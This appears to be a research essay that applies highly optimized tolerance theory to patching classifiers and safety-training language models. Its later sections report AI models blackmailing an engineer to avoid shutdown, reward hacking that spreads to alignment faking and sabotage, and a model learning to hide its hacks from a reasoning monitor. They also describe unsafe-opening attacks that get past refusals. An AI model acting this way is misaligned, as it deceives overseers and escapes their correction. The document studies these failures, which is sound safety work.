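Classifiers often learn shortcuts, features that usually accompany the right answer in training but have nothing to do with it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) created pictures of cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. The classifier has to label each car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a sedan or a cow for a truck. Only 0.25% of the pictures have both a mismatched background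 and a mismatched object.

Li and colleagues tried four patching methods that use labels marking which training pictures contain a misleading cue. They tested each method twice, first with labels for only the background and then with labels for only the object. In all eight tests, the classifier became worse at handling the unlabeled cue. The table shows the accuracies implied by their figures for an unpatched network, one of the four methods (DI), and their own method, Last Layer Ensemble.

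| Pictures | Share of training pictures | Unpatched | DI, background | DI, object | DI, both | Last Layer Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 100% | 97.6% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 89.0% | 96.7% |
| Only the background misleads | 4.75% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 94.6% |
| Only the object misleads | 4.75% | 86.4% | 67.7% | 97.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Both mislead | 0.25% | 28.4% | 69.5% | 58.4% | 89.4% | 90.8% |

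Patching the background made the classifier much worse on pictures with a misleading object, but more than doubled its accuracy on the rarest pictures. All eight patches improved accuracy on the rarest pictures. CutMix, a general-purpose technique not aimed at either cue, lowered that accuracy from 28% to about 10%.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the pattern with a model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right answer. Suppose the car itself counts for 3 points, the object for 4 and the background for 2. If only the object points to a wrong answer, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the classifier is right. A patch that makes the classifier ignore the background removes a shortcut that was helping on these pictures. The total falls to 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier is wrong.

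The worst case is a picture in which every cue misleads, for a total of 3 − 4 − 2 = −3. Each patch removes one of the subtractions, so in this model patching can't reduce accuracy on the hardest group of pictures, though it can on others. Patching every cue may not be necessary, because patching only the object leaves a total of at least 3 − 2 = 1, which makes the classifier always right.

This explanation does not require a limited supply of protection. Li and colleagues' results match the HOT prediction that a patch aimed at one fault can worsen another, but the cause may be the loss of a useful cue rather than a shortage of capacity or training.

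Alavi tested the idea on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Patching four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four could mislead the classifier. The harm was much smaller for photographs of birds with a misleading background or watermark. Patching either cue lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on pictures where only the other was misleading. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background patched, 85.8% with the watermark patched, and 98.2% with both patched. But when 5% of the pictures used to patch the background were labeled with the wrong bird, accuracy on the hardest group was 63.4%, lower than with no patch.

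The harm can also be tiny. Li and colleagues found that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to other pictures cut an unpatched network's accuracy by 25 points, and training against watermarks reduced this drop to 6 points. The drop from changing the background rose only from 5.19 to 5.34 points, but Li and colleagues still count this as amplifying a shortcut.

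These experiments measure only known shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 review, warns that removing them may lead a model to use unknown ones, which the usual tests would miss.

### Training on noise and testing in fog

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random noise and tested it on 15 kinds of image damage. They compared it with an unpatched network and with one trained using AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of changes to the pictures. The table gives some of the accuracies for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

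| Pictures | Unpatched | Trained on noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in poor light) | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Altered contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 71% |
| Average of all 15 kinds of damage | 77% | 83% | 86% |

Noise training produced all three outcomes. It improved accuracy on glass blur, which was not in the training, and seriously reduced accuracy in fog. Defocus blur showed the composition effect. In an equal mix of pictures with shot noise and defocus blur, the blurred pictures' share of errors rose from 32% to 68% after the patch. Accuracy on them had barely changed, but the model made fewer errors on the noisy pictures.

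The average improved by six points, so the patch was worthwhile if all 15 kinds of damage are equally common. But the gain on shot noise is about the same size as the loss on altered contrast. If those were the only two kinds, the patch would do net harm wherever altered contrast was more common than shot noise.

Yin and colleagues argue that random noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so a network trained on it relies more on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog and altered contrast disturb. When they added only broad, smooth disturbances to the pictures, the unpatched network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

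They acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. They also trained a network on artificial noise with the same balance of broad and fine disturbance as fog. In the thickest fog, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the unpatched network. A patch can therefore worsen the fault it is meant to fix if the training examples resemble that fault only in some respects.

AutoAugment improved accuracy on undamaged pictures and on every kind of damage except pixelation, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. In another experiment, they trained networks on every kind of damage but one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose in 12 of 13 cases, including a slight rise for fog. Some of the 13 kinds are similar, such as shot noise and speckle noise, but training on varied damage seems to protect against some kinds that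 weren't in the training. The losses from noise training therefore happened because the training was narrow, and the same kind of network could learn broader protection.

### Defending against several kinds of attack

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 against two kinds of alteration, a tiny change to every pixel and a larger change to a few pixels. An undefended network classified 0% of the altered pictures correctly with either kind.

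A network trained only against tiny changes got 71% of pictures right against those, but only 16% when the attacker could use either tiny changes or larger changes to a few pixels, whichever worked better on each picture. A network trained against both got 61% against the same attacker. Without a trade-off, it could have reached about 66%, the score of a network trained and tested only on the larger changes.

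None of these patches could lower the network's accuracy against the attacks, because it started at 0%. Training against tiny changes raised accuracy against larger ones to about 19%. The trade-off limits how much a patch can improve both kinds of robustness at once, whereas noise training made the network worse in fog.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that a trade-off can be unavoidable. In their example, each item has one strong clue to its category and many weak ones. An attacker who can make a large change to one feature can reverse the strong clue, and an attacker who can change every feature slightly can reverse all the weak ones. No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against the two attacks, no better than guessing between two categories. Extra capacity or training wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the clues. Real pictures are much more complicated, so the proof doesn't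 show that the same limit applies to them.

Training a network against two attacks separately also left it vulnerable to combinations of them. A network trained against tiny changes and against small rotations and shifts got 66% right when the attacker had to use one or the other, but 56% when the attacker could combine them.

A network trained to recognize handwritten digits despite three kinds of attack appeared to resist them all, but its accuracy fell to about 52% when Tramèr and Boneh used different methods to find image alterations that would fool it. Training had left some faults in place but made them harder to find with the original methods.

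### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

If protection is limited, larger models might suffer less from trade-offs. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on six kinds of disturbance, including colour changes, overlaid shapes and artistic styles. They measured how often a disturbance made a model misread a picture it had previously read correctly. This rate was about 13 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and about 3 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models usually have more training data, but when the researchers separated the two, size accounted for almost all the improvement.

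So the total amount of protection is not fixed, and a larger model can do better on both common and unusual pictures. However, these results are averages over the six kinds of disturbance, which could hide worse performance on one of them. They also compare different models rather than the same model with and without a patch. When Zimmerli and colleagues patched a smaller network by training it on pictures overlaid with geometric shapes, the protection carried over to new shapes but not to new colours.

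Studies from 2025 and 2026 of CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures and their captions, suggest that the trade-offs found in older networks persist. According to *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), CLIP versions trained against one kind of alteration remain vulnerable to others. In Alavi's tests, removing one of two shortcuts from a CLIP model affected the other in the direction the points model predicts.

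Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful recent experiment on patching larger models, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They collected 124 kinds of misleading cue in questions about pictures, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene seem rainy. They gave two vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, further training on some cues and tested them on others. They also tested the models without this training, so the results show the effect of each patch.

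| Further training | Llama, new misleading cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, new misleading cues | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Real pictures with misleading cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with misleading cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

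Training on many different cues made both models much better at handling cues that weren't in the training, so patches can also work on faults that developers haven't seen. But the largest gains came with large losses on ordinary questions. The patch protected against rare faults but made common ones more likely, which is the opposite of the usual worry about suppression.

If all errors are equally serious, the synthetic pictures help Llama only if misleading cues appear in more than about 30% of its questions. They are probably far less common than that. Yang and colleagues confirmed 124 cases among the roughly 56,000 questions they started with, though they checked only the questions that one strong model had answered wrongly. The patch could still be worthwhile if the mistakes caused by misleading cues are much more serious than other errors.

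Qwen improved by ten points on new cues when it trained on real pictures, with no loss on ordinary questions. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because each test included only about 25 of the real questions with misleading cues.

Other recent work shows where current models are weak, but not whether patching caused those weaknesses. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that vision-language models perform fairly well on images with many common kinds of damage, presumably because their training data contain plenty of examples. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), the worst failures came from a few kinds of damage, mostly ones that resample or distort the picture. Mild glass blur lowered the models' scores on one test by about 8 points, more than most other kinds of damage did even when severe.

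These models are robust to common damage and weak against a few less familiar kinds, as HOT predicts. But they are finished models, with no unpatched versions for comparison, so we can't tell whether training made them worse at handling distortion. They may always have been bad at it, and the weakness may stand out now because they have improved at nearly everything else.

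## Whether safety-trained language models are robust to common inputs and fragile to rare ones

A large language model starts as a base model, which developers have trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. If someone asks it how to do something harmful, it will often answer, because a question in text tends to be followed by an answer. In safety training, developers then train the model to imitate conversations in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. Next, they have it write its own replies, score these with a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

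The example conversations and the scored replies mostly cover situations that developers expect. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) would therefore predict a model that handles those situations well and fails badly in rare ones.

### What would count as evidence

Each of HOT's four signatures suggests a test, and each test needs a comparison.

| Signature of HOT | What to look for in a language model | What to compare it with |
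|---|---|---|
| Withstands expected shocks | Few harmful replies to plain harmful requests | The base model |
| Fragile to unexpected shocks | Many harmful replies to unusual inputs | The base model on the same inputs, or a model with broader safety training |
| Specialised structure | A few parts on which safe behaviour depends | The same parts before safety training |
| Heavy tail of failures | Rare failures that do far more harm than typical ones | The tail before safety training |

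Comparing a model before and after safety training matters because the training can worsen its failures on rare inputs, reduce them or leave them unchanged. If a model failed on all unusual inputs before training and fails on half of them afterward, the training has made it safer on unusual inputs as well as common ones, even though it still looks fragile.

A study can show a worse tail, where rare failures are more frequent or more harmful than without the patch, a hidden fault, which remains but no longer appears in tests, or a narrow repair, which fixes the tested cases and leaves related ones unchanged. Only a worse tail would confirm the worry that suppressing frequent small failures makes rare large ones more likely. None of the studies below set out to test HOT, so applying the theory to them is an inference.

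### Refusals that protect the first few words

Safety training works very well on plain harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to small versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained version to 0%. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%.

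Nearly all the safety-trained models' replies opened with a stock phrase. Llama's began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with an apology and a refusal, their rates of harmful answers fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, because text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to give a harmful answer. They also compared the base and safety-trained models token by token and found that safety training had greatly changed the models' predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but had changed later ones much less.

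The chance that a reply is harmful is the chance that it starts badly multiplied by the chance that it then continues badly. Suppose these are 80% and 90% in a base model, so 72% of its replies are harmful. Training that cuts only the first chance, to 0.1%, leaves 0.09% of replies harmful. Training that also cuts the second chance, to 5%, leaves 0.005%. A test with 330 requests would probably find no harmful replies from either trained model. But once a reply has started badly, the model with only the first chance cut continues badly 90% of the time, compared with 5% for the other.

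Qi and colleagues found that when a reply began with an unsafe opening instead of a refusal, the safety-trained Llama went on to produce harmful content in 42–57% of cases, depending on the length of the opening.

This matches HOT's second signature, but it doesn't show that safety training made unusual inputs more dangerous. If safety training barely changed the later predictions, the model should fail about as often as its base model would from the same starting point. Qi and colleagues also tried two other ways of getting past the safeguards on the same set of requests. In all three tests, the safety-trained Llama failed less often than the base model did on plain requests. This suggests that the hidden fault existed before safety training.

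The training gives the model little practice in recovering from a bad start. People who write example conversations don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad start for the scoring to penalise. Similarly, the forester in HOT's forest model leaves few firebreaks where sparks seldom land.

Qi and colleagues then gave Llama further training on 256 examples in which a reply starts unsafely but switches to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Its failure rate when a reply began unsafely fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. Failures also fell in the two other kinds of test, from 37% to 18% and from 55% to 11%, although the new examples did not imitate those attacks. The model became only slightly less useful, with its replies beating an older model's 49.5% of the time in a standard comparison,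 down from 51.8%.

So the weakness came largely from narrow training. The experiment added protection while taking little away from anything else, and in HOT's resource model that need not make any failure worse. It did not test what happens when developers move a fixed amount of training from rare cases to common ones.

Newer work also suggests that the weakness is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, safety training done in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard safety training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signals of harm inside a model become clearer as a harmful reply goes on, even if the model keeps writing it, so the information needed to stop is present well beyond the first few words.

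HOT systems should also be sensitive to small rearrangements, and Qi and colleagues tested something similar by training the models further on harmless tasks. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after it learned to summarise conversations, to 15.4% after it learned to write database queries, and to 3.3% after it learned school mathematics. When Qi and colleagues limited how much this training could change the first few tokens, all three rates stayed at or below 3.2%. Gemma's rate never rose above 2.9%, even without the limit, so the sensitivity varies widely between models. Llama's highest rate was also far below the base model's 68.6%.

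### When narrow training has broad effects

In HOT's resource model, each unit of protection works against only one kind of shock. Language models don't fit this assumption well, because training on one task can change behaviour on many others. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

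Hubinger (2025), with colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic actually uses. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, to pretend to accept its training goals and, when working as a coding agent, to attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code.

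These failures appeared in situations that the training did not cover, so they resemble a worse tail more closely than Qi and colleagues' results do. But the training rewarded cheating, whereas a patch is meant to remove a fault. The experiment shows that narrow training can have harmful effects far from its target, but it does not show that suppressing common faults has such effects.

The same model then received safety training with ordinary chat-like prompts and behaved well on chat-like tests. Those results would be poor grounds for trusting it as a coding agent, since that work looks very different from chat.

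### A few neurons that everything depends on

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports that deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring ones generally left 72–95% of a language model's predictions unchanged, but removing the first layer was catastrophic.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would destroy a model's ability to use language. They studied 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one of the largest, disabling three of its more than 1.1 billion neurons was enough.

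When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron disabled and 46% with two. With three disabled, the probability collapsed to 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

The combination of general robustness and a few critical parts looks like HOT's specialised structure. But it can't be a result of safety training, because Lad and colleagues found it in GPT-2 and Pythia, which had none. Optimisation during the original training might produce it, as HOT would suggest, but neither study shows that. Switching off a neuron is also unlike a rare input, since a user can't do it by asking an unusual question. Applying this test to safety would require finding the parts that refusals depend on and comparing them before and after safety training.

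### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

Developers may test a model on a few thousand queries before millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate what a small test will miss.

The same query can produce different replies, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour. A single reply reveals only whether the behaviour occurred that time. But researchers can estimate the underlying probability by asking repeatedly, or sometimes calculate it directly from the model's predictions. Jones and colleagues found that for the riskiest queries it rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If pₙ is the probability for the worst of n queries, then approximately

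−log pₙ = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that researchers estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Every tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log pₙ by the same factor.

Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the worst produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, so −log pₙ is 4 (in base 10). The tenth-worst, which stands in for the worst of 100, does so once in a million attempts, so −log pₙ is 6. The shrinking factor is 4/6, or two-thirds. The forecast of −log pₙ for 10,000 queries is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67, which is a probability of about 1 in 460.

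The second column of the table continues this calculation. The third column shows a hypothetical patched model that does much better in the test but has a shrinking factor of one-half.

| Number of queries | Worst query, unpatched model | Worst query, patched model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 1,000 |
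| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 32 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | 1 in 6 |

The patched model's worst query is a hundred times less likely than the unpatched model's to produce the behaviour in the test, but more than twice as likely to produce it when the worst is taken from a million queries. If the formula held for all queries and users sent each one once, the unpatched model would produce the behaviour about 1.3 times per million queries and the patched one about 1.5 times. A worse tail would look like this, and developers who tried each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures from either model.

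Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across a wider range of settings. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones, were too low 72% of the time. Their method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off.

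The forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries. People trying to defeat a safeguard will switch methods when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, reaching totals well short of the billions a popular model can receive.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses estimates for 30% of 7,725 queries to model the risk from the other 70%. Many of these queries are paraphrases of one another, so the unseen ones are not very different from those used to make the model.

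These methods can reveal hidden faults, but they haven't shown that safety training worsens the tail. Jones and colleagues included two safety-trained models and their base models, but pooled the results to judge the forecasts' accuracy. They also forecast how likely a failure is, not how much harm it does, so a regular rise in probability is not the heavy tail of failure sizes that HOT predicts. A developer could still use the method to check whether the curves for a model before and after a patch cross as they do in the table. The comparison should also allow for any extra queries that people send once they trust the patched model more.

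### Training on cases that resemble the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

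| Further training | Amount of training text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first patch had surprisingly little effect, even though every example showed an assistant declining to misbehave in a situation much like the test. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values worked much better.

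Kutasov and colleagues then used automated audits to look for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, even when it greatly improved results on the test. The model trained on examples of giving advice did best in the audits, although in those examples the user, not the model, faced the dilemma.

Training on test-like cases therefore helped only on cases similar to the test. The study compares the same model with and without the patch, as a good test of patching should. Outside the test, it reports a lack of improvement rather than an increase in misbehaviour, so it isn't evidence that the patch made rare large failures more likely.

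The patch did make the remaining fault harder to see. Kutasov and colleagues call such patches risky because they make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training left those cases out. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

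Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail resulted mostly from a gap in safety training, rather than from later training that accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all of the safety training had used ordinary chat, while in the blackmail scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. They think that in such unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from its original training text, including science fiction in which machines turn against people. Like Qi and colleagues' results, this account suggests that the fault existed before safety training, which did not correct it.

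Successful patches can protect against cases that developers haven't listed. Anthropic trained a model on documents about its constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about well-behaved AI. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to the safety exercises also produced a small improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

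In the resource model, a designer who misses a rare shock leaves the system poorly protected against it. Teaching a language model general principles seems to protect it against some unforeseen shocks, and the advice examples did this with about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of test-like cases. This makes a trade-off between common and rare faults less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and they warn that their tests cannot rule out other dangerous behaviour. Anthropic has since found frontier models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript in other simulated settings. Without results from unpatched models in the same settings, we can't tell whether patching contributed to these failures. The failures may only have become noticeable once blackmail was rare.

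### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google used a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to this written reasoning.

The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the hacking-related terms would have thought the penalty was working.

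If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's written reasoning would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed about four times as many hacks.

This is a hidden fault. Google has good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks, because the model kept mentioning them at a roughly constant rate in a comparable run where its reasoning was not exposed to the penalty. That comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the penalty also caused the increase in hacking. The run was also small and was not used to train any released model.

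Crews hid workplace injuries deliberately to protect a bonus, but this concealment required no intent, because training made the model less likely to produce reasoning that mentioned a shortcut. Hidden shortcuts could still lead to larger failures if developers trusted the model with more important work because its reasoning mentioned none.

*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, reports the same pattern. Moderate training against a monitor that read the models' reasoning improved their behaviour, but too much taught them to cheat without revealing their intent. The study suggests that developers may have to accept a smaller improvement to keep the reasoning useful as a warning. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.
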